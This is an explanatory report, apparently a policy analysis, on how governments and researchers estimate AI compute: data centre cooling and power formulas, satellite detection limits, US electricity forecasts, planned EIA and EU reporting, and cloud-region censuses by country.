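Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the capacity of the cooling equipment limits how much computing a building can support. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how capacity depends on visible features, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space of the unit. It then calculates:

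IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Multiplying IT power by the peak PUE gives the power of the whole facility. The peak PUE is slightly higher than the yearly average because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for other companies unless it has better information.

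Suppose, for illustration, that a building has 60 chillers, that each can remove 2 MW of heat and that the cooling overhead is 1.2. The IT power is then 100 MW, and with a peak PUE of 1.4 the facility needs 140 MW. The next step is:

chips = IT power ÷ power per installed chip

The power per installed chip includes a share of the power used by other IT equipment. For Nvidia's GB200, this raises the chip's 1,200 watts by a factor of 1.74, to about 2,090 watts. A building with 100 MW of IT power can therefore power about 48,000 GB200 chips, or about 121,000 H100e at 2.53 H100e per chip.

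The Abilene figures agree closely with this calculation. Each building has 103 MW of IT power, enough for about 49,000 chips by the formula, and Epoch AI uses a figure of 50,000, or 127,000 H100e. This match is only weak evidence that the formula works for sites with other hardware, because the factor of 1.74 comes from the specifications of the type of server used at Abilene.

Two details in Nvidia's product descriptions can each make an estimate wrong by a factor of two. A GB200 module contains two GPUs, so "50,000 GB200s" could mean either modules or GPUs. Epoch AI finds that people in the industry usually mean GPUs. Nvidia also tends to list speeds "with sparsity", a technique for skipping zeros in a calculation, and these figures are twice the speed that applies to most workloads.

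An analyst who knows the number and type of chips can use the chip formula in reverse to calculate IT power. Epoch AI trusts this method more than the cooling formula, but companies seldom publish the numbers. More often, Epoch AI has to infer the chip type from the owner's purchases, assuming that chips are deployed one quarter later. This risks circular reasoning, because some of its ownership figures, such as xAI's, come from its own analysis of data centres, so it uses only ownership data that have an independent source.

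The choice of chip can matter more than any error in the power estimate. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the IT power of each building at Google's Nebraska site at 79 MW. The first building opened in April 2024 with an estimated 40,000 H100e, and the third, which opened around the end of June 2026, has about 111,000. Epoch AI expects a fifth building in 2028 to have about 400,000, ten times as many as the first on the same power, because newer chips do more calculations per watt. Estimating computing capacity therefore requires knowing the chip type, which an electricity planner could do without.

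The database also includes a cost estimate for each site, which Epoch AI calculates by multiplying IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion for land and construction. Because the estimate is derived from IT power, it is not an independent check on the site's size.

### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI compared six estimates of the power of one Abilene building, some from companies' figures and some from its own formulas. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. The highest is 37% above the lowest, which is good agreement for such different kinds of evidence. In September 2026 Oracle said that six buildings represented 618 MW, or 103 MW each, which matches the IT power Crusoe had reported earlier. Both figures are presumably the design capacity, and neither is a measurement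 of the electricity the computers use.

At Omaha, Epoch AI tested the cooling model against a permit. An image of one building shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model calculates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW from these. The permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which is equivalent to about 212 MW using standard conversions.

The match is impressive, but it tests only the first half of the method. The formula assumes that cooling capacity lies between IT power and facility power, so 210.5 MW of cooling should mean at least 175 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.2. Epoch AI lists the building at 79 MW. Google may have installed spare towers or may run them well below their rated capacity. In either case, someone with only the image and the formula would have overestimated the building's IT power by more than a factor of two.

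At sites with another reference value, such as a known number of chips, the model's estimates are between 77% and 118% of that value. However, Epoch AI adjusted the model partly to fit these references, and the errors were larger before it did so. More cautiously, it expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the 100 MW building above, this means a range of 71 to 140 MW, or roughly 87,000 to 170,000 H100e if the chips are GB200s.

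The worst published error came from confusing two kinds of cooling. Epoch AI first took the rows of large fans at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers, and the model gave 1.5 GW for a single building, too much for its size. The equipment turned out to be air-cooled condensers, which remove far less heat per fan because they do not evaporate water. The two were easy to confuse because Microsoft's fans are 20 feet (6.1 metres) across, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center*, about as big as those on Omaha's towers. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts the building at 369 MW of IT power, a quarter of the first result. The researchers caught the error because the result was absurd, and they might have missed an error of 50%.

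### Dates and forecasts

A building can look finished in satellite images months before all its chips are running. At Abilene, the evidence varies a good deal from one step of the build-out to the next.

| Date | IT power in operation | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 26, 2025 | 103 MW | Building 1 looks finished in an image, while building 2 still has trucks and construction equipment around it |
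| December 24, 2025 | 206 MW | A state filing gives this as the expected completion date for building 2, which looks finished in an image from January |
| May 23, 2026 | 412 MW | Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in March, but Oracle said in April that only 200 MW were operating |
| September 10, 2026 | 618 MW | Oracle says it has delivered six buildings to its customer |
| November 1, 2026 | 824 MW | Epoch AI extrapolates from the progress of building 3 |

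Crusoe announced in September 2025 that the first phase, with two buildings, was live. Cleanview therefore lists 200 MW for that month, twice Epoch AI's figure. Both figures could be right, because a building can have power before all its chips are installed.

A wrong date can cause a large error in estimated capacity. Epoch AI had expected buildings 3 and 4 to be running by April 1, 2026. Its *Changelog* records that, after Oracle's statement, Epoch AI moved that date to late May and the date for the last two buildings from July to November. Without that correction, the database would have shown twice the site's real capacity for about seven weeks. This error is larger than the factor of 1.4 for power, and counting the fans more accurately would not have prevented it.

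The newest entry, the opening date for building 8, is also the weakest. Epoch AI reasoned that building 8 looked in March 2026 roughly as building 3 had in September 2025, and that building 3 opened seven months later. It has since moved building 3's opening to late May, which makes the gap eight months, so the same reasoning would now put building 8's opening in late November. Oracle has given no date for the last two buildings, which account for a quarter of the site's listed capacity.

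Forecasts of construction have been less accurate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that Abilene would pass 1 GW of facility power in July 2026, but Epoch AI's current timeline puts this in November. It also forecast that Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio would pass 1 GW in May 2026, but Prometheus is not among the five largest sites that Epoch AI listed in late November. The fifth has 473 MW of IT power, so Prometheus can have no more than about 660 MW of facility power even at a peak PUE of 1.4. Part of the shortfall may come from reclassification, since an industry expert told Epoch AI in April that several of the buildings it had counted at Prometheus were not for AI.

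Companies sometimes change their plans. Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected that the Wisconsin site would have four buildings and draw 3.3 GW by late 2027. Images from May 2026 show that Microsoft had reshaped the ground for a new layout. Epoch AI now expects 11 buildings with 2.26 GW of IT power by May 2028, which is about 2.7 GW for the whole facility at a peak PUE of 1.2. A grid planner who had relied on the first projection would have prepared for about a fifth more power than Epoch AI now expects, and would have done so half a year too early.

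### What the database leaves out

When the database opened in November 2025, its 13 sites, all in the United States, contained about 15% of the world's AI compute. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide because the calculation divides the estimated capacity at known sites by a total estimated from chip sales, and both estimates are uncertain.

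Epoch AI leaves out some data centres because it concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, though it accepts smaller ones outside the United States. Sites under 100 MW get less press coverage, but many of them together could contain a lot of computing capacity. Permit documents are harder to obtain in some countries and in some parts of the United States.

The cooling model does not work for Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet a single building can contain tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as racks use more power. Satellite images also cannot show who uses a data centre, and contracts between cloud companies and AI developers are often secret.

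SemiAnalysis sells a much broader product, the *Datacenter Industry Model*, which tracks more than 6,000 facilities and over 200 companies, with forecasts to 2032. Its sources include property records, permits, satellite images and government records obtained through freedom-of-information requests, and it uses computer vision to read images faster. The number of facilities is not comparable with Epoch AI's 96 sites because it covers data centres in general and counts them individually. SemiAnalysis also goes further in assigning capacity to users, and for OpenAI and Anthropic it estimates the split between training and inference in each building. Images do not show these splits, and outsiders cannot test the estimates because the model is not public. Customers receive it as a workbook with quarterly updates.

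The guide from the Federation of American Scientists, written by a trained image analyst who worked on Epoch AI's database, explains how to identify equipment and follow construction but leaves the power calculations to Epoch AI. It is also more cautious about those calculations. For Colossus, it reports that Epoch AI's cooling calculations gave a range of 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

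In late 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that the number of chips, their type and their power use are difficult to extract from satellite images. The guide accepts that images cannot show chips but defends using them to check construction and roughly estimate capacity. Heim and Pilz are still right about chip types, as the Omaha buildings show. Power estimates since then have been better than their argument would suggest, at least where the cooling equipment is outside and the analyst identifies it correctly.

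For a government, the three sources complement each other. Epoch AI's entries are free and list their evidence, so officials can check them site by site. SemiAnalysis has broader coverage but charges for it. The guide would help a ministry that wants to train its own analysts.

### Sites nobody has announced

All the sites discussed so far left some public trace that analysts could use to find them. Several recent papers on verifying international AI agreements examine whether a data centre could be found without such a trace. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives the most specific answer, considering sites of three sizes.

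| Size of site | Power draw | Usual cooling | Where similar cooling or power use occurs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 H100e | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills, large hospital campuses |
| 1,000 H100e | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores |
| 100 H100e | about 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | A large share of commercial buildings |

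Researchers have concluded that satellites can reliably detect sites above 10 MW and that detection becomes much harder below that. A building for 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres but has cooling equipment normally found on much larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100 equivalents has the same cooling equipment as a mid-sized hospital. A site with 100 fits into a 12-metre container, and its cooling looks like a shop's air conditioning.

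The 10 MW limit comes mainly from a test of a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer for classifying satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. The sample included no data centres between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the test does not show where in that range detection starts to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they depend on this single analysis and that more effort might find smaller sites. One of the missed sites was a small university cluster, the kind of system that the OECD described as a way of spreading AI skills. Satellite images are therefore least useful for countries whose AI compute consists mainly of such clusters.

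Recognising a data centre in a picture is also easier than searching a whole country for one. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could find even very large data centres without some idea of the location, because the buildings can look too generic. When Epoch AI's researchers made their discovery in Mississippi, they knew which county to search. A national search would also produce thousands of false alarms in a country with millions of commercial buildings, even if a program wrongly flagged only one building in a thousand.

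Thermal images could add evidence that a site is running. In March 2026, the company SatVu launched a satellite that measures heat at up to 3.5 metres per pixel. The Federation of American Scientists expects it to detect useful signs from buildings and equipment, but for now the guide treats this as a subject for future research. Thermal cameras on drones have already worked at known sites. Common Dreams reports that journalists used one to establish that 45 gas generators were running at once at a data centre in Vineland, New Jersey. Thermal images are good evidence of activity, but many industrial sites give off heat, and the images do not identify the computers inside.

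Electricity records have a similar limitation. AI data centres draw a large and fairly steady load day and night, unlike most offices and shops, and a utility would notice a customer using 10 MW. But Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres of that size worldwide, most of them not specifically for AI, and of 137 large cryptocurrency mines in the United States. At 100 kW, there are millions of comparable electricity users. Combining the two methods helps, because a building with unremarkable cooling may still use an unusual amount of electricity. However, only the utility has records for individual customers, so this works best for a government looking at its own territory.

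The amount of computing that fits under the 10 MW limit also grows every year. 10 MW supports about 10,000 H100e with H100s, about 12,000 with the GB200s at Abilene, and about 50,000 at the efficiency Epoch AI projects for Omaha's fifth building. If detection depends on heat and power, satellites could miss increasingly large amounts of computing unless the methods improve.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that governments should focus on tracking chips from the factory onwards. They calculate that 5,000 H100s need only about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and they expect that developers will become able to train one model across many sites of that size. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, likewise treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods, such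 as monitoring devices attached to the chips and whistleblower protections.

Both papers set a demanding standard because they are about what would convince one state that another is keeping an agreement. Scher and Thiergart think watching data centres may be enough for domestic regulation. That is plausible for the biggest sites, which a national regulator could confirm by visiting them or writing to the owner. For a cluster of 1,000 H100e, the regulator would first have to learn that it exists, and purchase records or a registration duty would be much more likely to reveal it than satellite images.

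## What electricity records and hardware shipment data show

Market research companies such as IDC and Omdia sell estimates of how many servers and AI chips manufacturers ship. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which does research for the US Department of Energy, uses these data to add up the equipment in US data centres and calculate how much electricity that equipment uses. The result is one of the most detailed estimates of data centre electricity use.

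*2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) sets out the full method, and *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, June 2026) updates it. The update estimates that US data centres used 192 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. For 2030 it forecasts 649 TWh, or an 11.8% share, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%.

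### From shipments to electricity

The model first works out how much equipment is in use:

equipment in use = last year's equipment + new shipments − retirements

The model assumes that all machines of a given type last equally long, so the number retired each year equals the number shipped one lifetime earlier. For servers with AI chips, the assumed lifetime is five years. The model estimates that 1.5 million of these servers were shipped to the United States in 2024 and that 4.2 million were in use by the end of that year.

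The second step is the average power of each type of server:

average power = utilisation × operating power + (1 − utilisation) × idle power

Utilisation here is roughly the share of the year that the server is busy. Rated power is the maximum on the specification sheet, and operating power is a fraction of it. Berkeley Lab takes the rated power of Nvidia servers from Nvidia's specification sheets and uses Omdia's estimates for servers with AMD, Amazon and Google chips. It sets the idle power of AI servers at 20% of rated power, based on measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory.

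The model multiplies the average power of a server by the number of servers and the 8,760 hours in a year to estimate their annual energy use. It does the same for storage and networking equipment, then multiplies the total by power usage effectiveness (PUE) to add cooling and electrical losses. The PUE values come from simulations of cooling systems in different facility types and locations.

Suppose two identical AI servers, one used for training and the other for inference, each have a rated power of 10 kilowatts, an operating power of 8 and an idle power of 2. Berkeley Lab assumes 80% utilisation for training, so the training server would average 6.8 kilowatts. For inference it assumes utilisation rising to only 20% by 2030, because companies need enough servers for the busiest hours and many are idle the rest of the time. At 20%, the inference server would average 3.2 kilowatts. With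 a PUE of 1.14, the training server would account for 68 megawatt-hours a year and the inference server for 32.

### How reliable the shipment data are

IDC's analysts use reports from server manufacturers, data on chip and memory production, and interviews with industry experts. For AI chips, they also estimate sales revenue and divide it by modelled average prices, much as Epoch AI does. The two counts could therefore share some errors, so agreement between them would be weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods.

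IDC's and Epoch AI's chip counts for 2024 don't agree very well. The model's input for that year, which comes from IDC, is just over 7 million AI chips, of which 73%, or about 5.1 million, were GPUs. If H100s and H200s, the dominant types, made up even half of those GPUs, the United States alone would have received about 2.6 million of them, nearly as many as the 2.67 million Hopper chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide. Either IDC's count is too high, Epoch AI's is too low, or their categories differ more than the names suggest.

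IDC also has trouble counting custom chips, such as Google's TPUs. It has only a global estimate and assigns all of it to the United States, although Google rents out TPUs in Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Taiwan as well. Omdia's global count of custom chips is much higher than IDC's, possibly because it includes some chips that are not for AI.

Forecasts are even less reliable. Customers place orders six months to two years ahead, and beyond that analysts have little evidence to use. Smith and colleagues compared successive editions of the data and found that IDC had cut its forecast of AI chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half. Over roughly the same period, forecast revenue rose because manufacturers were moving to fewer, larger and more expensive chips.

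IDC forecasts high-end GPUs in B300-equivalents, based on the number and size of the silicon dies. This works for estimating electricity use, which rises with die size, but not for computing capacity, because newer designs get more calculations out of the same area of silicon. A ministry that bought the forecast would still need its own assumptions about chip speed to convert it to H100-equivalents.

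It would also have trouble publishing the evidence. Berkeley Lab bought IDC's data and received free access to Omdia's paid product, and S&P Global supplied more data. Outsiders can check the lab's formulas and assumptions but would have to buy most of the inputs.

### What drives the range for 2030

Smith and colleagues changed one or two assumptions at a time to see how much each mattered. They then combined the extremes and added a little uncertainty about chip lifetimes and training.

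| Scenario | Electricity in 2030 (TWh) | Share of US electricity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All low assumptions together | 521 | 9.5% |
| 15% fewer AI chips | 578 | 10.5% |
| AI chips last four years instead of five | 590 | 10.7% |
| Main forecast | 649 | 11.8% |
| 15% more custom AI chips | 664 | 12.1% |
| Inference servers busier, with higher idle power | 782 | 14.2% |
| All high assumptions together | 843 | 15.3% |

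The behaviour of inference servers matters most. In that scenario, inference servers have 30% utilisation instead of 20%, and idle AI servers draw 30% of their rated power instead of 20%. For the 10-kilowatt server above, with training weighted at one-fifth, these changes raise average power by 28%, from 3.9 to 5.0 kilowatts. Smith and colleagues report the same percentage increase for AI servers as a whole.

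There is little evidence for the assumptions about idle power and utilisation. Some industry experts told Berkeley Lab that idle power could reach 50% of rated power in commercial data centres, because operators keep servers in a more active state so that they respond faster, but a hardware architect at a large chip manufacturer supported the original 20%. The 2024 edition assumed 40% utilisation for inference, and the lab halved that on the advice of experts, without measurements to confirm it.

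The range of 9.5% to 15.3% is a stress test and has no stated probability. Smith and colleagues think it unlikely that every assumption would be wrong in the same direction. But the range leaves out some possibilities, because no scenario has more GPUs than IDC forecasts. The 15% reduction is also small compared with IDC's past revisions, even if part of those revisions came from the switch to larger chips.

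PUE is the same in all scenarios, but the published values are hard to reconcile. AI servers account for 55% of data centre electricity in 2030, and the facilities that house AI equipment have an average PUE of 1.136. For the average across all data centres to be 1.36, the remaining equipment would need a PUE of about 2, compared with a national average of 1.55 in 2018. In the model, many AI servers may be in less efficient buildings. If that placement is wrong, the forecast is somewhat too high.

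Other forecasts differ by more than Berkeley Lab's own range. In early 2025, the International Energy Agency used a broadly similar method and forecast about 430 TWh for 2030, a third less than the lab's forecast. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to assumptions about shipments.

Estimates differ even for past years. The Energy Institute estimates that US data centres used nearly 313 TWh in 2025 (McCarthy, 2026). Berkeley Lab's growth rate of 22% implies about 234 TWh for the same year. The Energy Institute's figure is a third higher, and different definitions may explain part of the difference. Berkeley Lab, for instance, excludes cryptocurrency mining.

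### Adding up 403 sites

In *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, a Harvard-led team, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, worked from data on buildings instead of equipment. They collected data on 403 hyperscale data centres, the largest class, and checked the sites against satellite images. They estimate that these sites used 93.66 TWh between May 2024 and April 2025, about half of Berkeley Lab's total for 2024, which also covers the many smaller data centres.

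The team assumed that every site used 66.3% of its power capacity on average over the year. That implies the 403 sites had a combined capacity of about 16.1 GW, an average of 40 MW each. If they had averaged 50% of that capacity, they would have used 71 TWh, and at 80%, 113 TWh. Using one rate for all sites also hides the differences between them. A site that trains models day and night uses much more of its capacity than one that is half empty.

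Shipment data include servers in small and unannounced sites, which a site list misses, but do not show where those servers are. A site list shows that 142 of the 403 data centres are in Virginia, which matters to grid planners there, and anyone can check an entry against an image. Neither approach uses electricity meters. Neither shows how much of the computing is AI, because hyperscale sites also run cloud storage, online shops and social networks.

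### Why electricity is a weak measure of AI compute

The inference scenario adds 133 TWh to US electricity use in 2030 without adding any chips. A count in H100e measures the chips' capacity, but electricity use also depends on how much they are used. Rising consumption can therefore mean that a country has more AI compute or that it is using the same compute more.

Electricity records are also ambiguous because chips differ in efficiency. The first and fifth buildings at Google's Omaha site would look the same in these records if they drew equal power, even though their computing capacity is expected to differ tenfold.

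The word "power" also covers several quantities that people in the industry do not always distinguish:

| Quantity | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Interconnection capacity | The most power that a site has asked the grid operator to supply, including a margin |
| Nameplate capacity | The computing load that the building's electrical equipment can support |
| Peak demand | The most power that the site actually draws |
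| Average demand | Annual energy divided by the hours in a year |

Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh equals an average demand of 74 GW. Smith and colleagues estimate that sites use about 50% of their interconnection capacity on average, so they put the interconnection capacity needed in 2030 at 148 GW. They describe the 50% figure as poorly documented, and operators are trying to raise it. Smith also warned in a conference presentation, *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, that nameplate capacity does not directly correspond to any value that would give a site's electricity consumption.

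Contracts may also be for buildings that do not exist yet, so a utility's records could overstate a site's computing capacity. The records could also miss some sites altogether because those sites generate their own electricity.

### From annual electricity to H100e

An estimator who has only a national electricity figure can convert it as follows:

H100e = annual energy × AI share ÷ (8,760 hours × PUE × load × IT power per H100e)

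Load is the average power of the computing equipment as a share of its IT power. The example below uses the 234 TWh that Berkeley Lab's figures imply for 2025, a PUE of 1.14, and 1 kilowatt of IT power per H100e, which is roughly right for H100s. The AI shares are illustrative. The loads are close to the averages for the 10-kilowatt server, which are 68% for training alone and 39% for a fleet that mostly does inference.

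| | Low AI share, high load | High AI share, low load |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI share of data centre electricity | 20% | 40% |
| Energy for AI | 46.8 TWh | 93.6 TWh |
| Average facility power for AI | 5.3 GW | 10.7 GW |
| Average power of AI equipment | 4.7 GW | 9.4 GW |
| Load | 70% | 40% |
| IT power | 6.7 GW | 23.4 GW |
| AI compute | 6.7 million H100e | 23.4 million H100e |

The two results differ by a factor of 3.5, even though both use the same electricity figure and the same type of chip. Using the Energy Institute's 313 TWh would raise both by a third. Assuming a fleet as efficient as the GB200s at Abilene would raise them by about a fifth.

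The higher result is wrong because manufacturers had sold only about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025. A more realistic figure for the middle of that year is 8.6 million, or 72% of the roughly 12 million H100e sold by then. That figure fits an AI share of either about 26% at the higher load or 15% at the lower load. Sales data can therefore rule out some combinations of assumptions, but it is not possible to tell from the electricity total which of the remaining ones is right.

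The calculation is also partly circular. Berkeley Lab calculated electricity use from shipments of servers and chips rather than measuring it, so an estimator who converts the result back to chips is mostly reversing the lab's arithmetic with less information. Only metered data would provide an independent check.

### What the US government plans to collect

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical arm of the US Department of Energy, is the agency that would collect metered data, and it has been trying to do so for some years. As part of its 2018 survey of commercial buildings, it studied 50 data centres to see whether it could publish separate statistics on data centres. EIA's *2018 CBECS Data Center Pilot Results* (2021) concluded that this would require a high-quality list of sites and the industry's cooperation. In 2024 the agency used emergency powers to start a survey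 of cryptocurrency mines, but Kearney reports that the survey was halted.

In March 2026, EIA (2026) launched three voluntary pilot studies and identified 196 companies with data centres in the areas they covered. It chose web surveys for Texas and Washington state, and interviews for Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. Each company was to report on at least one data centre, so even if every company had responded, the results would not have added up to a regional total.

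In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA (2026) said the questions covered annual electricity consumption, on-site power generation, type of data centre, floor space, year of construction, PUE, cooling and "server metrics". To reduce the work for companies, the agency gave each one only some of the questions. It also planned a second round of pilots in at least three more states by the end of September, followed by a mandatory national survey.

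The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed a national survey of data centre energy use on November 27, 2026. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) describes the notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Form EIA-872 would go to every data centre with an IT design capacity of at least 1 MW. The agency expects about 1,400 respondents, who would each spend nearly nine hours a year on the form. It is accepting comments until January 26, 2027, and plans to run the first survey later that year to collect data for 2026.

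The threshold is low enough to include sites that satellite searches can easily miss. The definition of a site is also broad, covering separate parts of buildings as well as campuses whose buildings share power and cooling, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

It is still unclear whether the agency will ask about AI chips. According to Voltgrid News, the notice says the form would cover "energy consumption and energy-related physical and operational characteristics" but does not list the questions. That description could cover chip numbers and the pilots' server metrics, but a question about the total number of servers would fit it equally well. The notice also doesn't say whether companies would have to reply, although the agency had told Warren that it planned a mandatory survey.

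The answers would be public only as aggregate statistics, but they would settle much of the disagreement over the electricity total, such as the gap between 234 and 313 TWh for 2025. They would narrow the estimate of AI compute much less unless the form separated AI equipment from other equipment.

*Information is Power* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that Congress require such a breakdown. Operators would report electricity use separately for computing equipment, cooling and power delivery, and split AI work into training and inference. These figures would supply the AI share in the conversion above and improve the estimate of load. The number and model of the chips would be even more useful, because the agency could then calculate H100e without the electricity data.

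Edwards (2026), in *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water use*, reports that Representative Eugene Vindman introduced the Data Center Oversight Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, in late October. Operators would have to disclose who owns each data centre, how much energy and water it uses and what costs could fall on other utility customers. They could be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to report or for giving misleading information. The agency would publish information on both proposed and existing sites. The owners' names could be the most useful part for estimating AI compute, since they would help analysts link a site to a company's chip purchases.

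### Registers of large electricity users

Grid operators have their own reasons to find out about data centres, because a sudden change in a very large customer's demand can affect the whole network. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid across 13 states, proposed a register of large users in July 2026. *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* (Aton, 2026) reports that the plan would also have allowed PJM to cut these users' power during shortages.

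In October, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission rejected most of PJM's wider plan for large users. According to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026), the commission objected that cutting power to users without matching new generation intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory. It did not reject the register, and 商傳媒 reports that utilities will have to list customers with a demand of 50 MW or more.

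The same report describes two further measures. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets technical standards for the grid, has proposed rules for computing loads of at least 50 megawatts that connect at 100 kilovolts or more. A bill that Congress passed on December 1, 2026, also requires the Energy Information Administration to add computing sites to Form EIA-861, the annual survey that utilities fill in. Information from utilities has the big advantage of not depending on a reply from the data centre's owner.

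A register with a 50 MW threshold would cover only sites large enough for roughly 50,000 H100e or more, and many of those are already visible in satellite images. It would improve estimates of AI compute mainly by providing a reliable figure for each site's power demand, which analysts now estimate from cooling equipment and company statements. It would not show which chips a site uses, and it could include factories and other large electricity users.

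### The European Union's reporting duty

The European Union's revised Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 already requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report every year. That threshold is half the one proposed in the United States. Operators report their installed IT power, energy and water use, waste heat and use of renewable energy to a European database. They also report general measures of server and storage capacity, but not how many AI chips they have.

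The public can see only aggregate figures from the database. A government can use these to learn how much power its data centres have and how efficiently they use it. To estimate AI compute, it would still have to assume what share of that power goes to AI and which type of chip is used. The operators know both, and a future version of the European form could include them without a new reporting system.

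## Mapping AI compute by country

Researchers have turned to cloud providers' catalogues, lists of known AI supercomputers and customs records to compare AI compute across countries, because neither chip sales nor satellite images are enough.

### The cloud census

Anyone who rents computing from Amazon or Alibaba has to choose a cloud region, and the provider's website lists the chips available there. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins used these lists to map AI compute. In October 2023 they recorded every region of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, and checked each one for five types of Nvidia GPU: the V100 (2017), the A100 (2020), the H100 (2023), and the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed for China. They did not find the A800 or H800 in any region.

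The six providers had 187 regions in 39 economies. Of these, 101 regions in 30 economies offered at least one of the chips.

| | Regions with AI chips | With H100s | With A100s | With V100s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 22 | 8 | 18 | 17 |
| China | 27 | 0 | 9 | 19 |
| European Union | 9 | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| Rest of the world | 43 | 0 | 13 | 38 |
| World | 101 | 9 | 48 | 81 |

The EU row is the sum of the member states' entries. The paper's own EU total is 11 regions with AI chips, apparently because it includes Switzerland and Turkey.

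China had the most regions with AI chips, but two-thirds of them offered nothing newer than the V100. The United States had eight of the nine regions with H100s, and the Netherlands had the other. The leading country therefore depends on whether one counts all regions with AI chips or only those with H100s.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues call the 17 economies with A100s or H100s the "Compute North", because those chips are good enough for training. They call the 13 with only V100s, which are more suitable for inference, the "Compute South", and all other countries the "Compute Desert". The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* describes this census as a pilot for the organisation's own method. It counts 13 OECD members with chips for training and four with chips only for inference. The census table shows that these four were Chile, Mexico, Switzerland and Turkey.

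The researchers also interviewed ten experts, including three from large cloud providers, but none could or would say how many chips any region had. Providers treat those numbers as highly confidential. The experts generally agreed that a US region probably had more chips of a given type than a region elsewhere, so AI compute was probably more concentrated than the table suggests.

They also suggested why the older chips were more widespread. Developers can train a model far from its users, so providers gain by putting their best chips in a few large sites. Inference benefits more from being near users, since a voice assistant, for instance, becomes annoying if every answer has to cross an ocean.

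The same researchers, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, repeated the census in a paper published in 2025, *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"). It covered nine providers with about 70% of the global market, including three new ones, the European companies Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found 225 regions, of which 132, in 33 countries, had AI chips. Of these countries, 24 had hardware for training and nine had hardware only for inference.

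Part of the increase from 101 to 132 comes from wider coverage. European companies run six of the 132, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*, and the first census did not cover any European providers. In 2023 Argentina, Chile and Peru each had a region with V100s, but in the later census Brazil was the only South American country with any AI chips. The providers may have withdrawn their V100s, or the researchers may have stopped counting such old chips. In either case, a country can drop out of the census without losing much computing capacity.

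### The OECD's four tiers

The OECD has since automated the method. Its software queries each provider's public interface for a list of availability zones, which are the smallest locations a customer can choose and which may each contain several data centres. It then retrieves the types of machine on offer in each zone and the chips they contain. The OECD sorts the chips into four tiers:

| Tier | Suitable for | Examples |
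| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Training, fine-tuning and inference | A100, H100, B300, Trainium2, TPU v7 |
| 2 | Fine-tuning and inference | V100, A10, L4 |
| 3 | Inference only | T4, Inferentia2 |
| 4 | No AI work | Tesla P4, Tesla M60 |

Fine-tuning means adapting an existing model with a little more training. The OECD assigns each zone the tier of its best chip and puts zones without GPUs in a fifth category. It then counts the zones in each country and calculates the share in each tier.

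The result can be very misleading about how much compute a country has. Suppose country A has four zones, one with 100,000 B300s and three with no GPUs, and country B has two zones with one A100 each. All of B's zones are in tier 1, compared with a quarter of A's, yet A has about 227,000 H100e and B has 0.6. Counting zones instead of taking shares would not help, because B would still have two in tier 1 and A only one.

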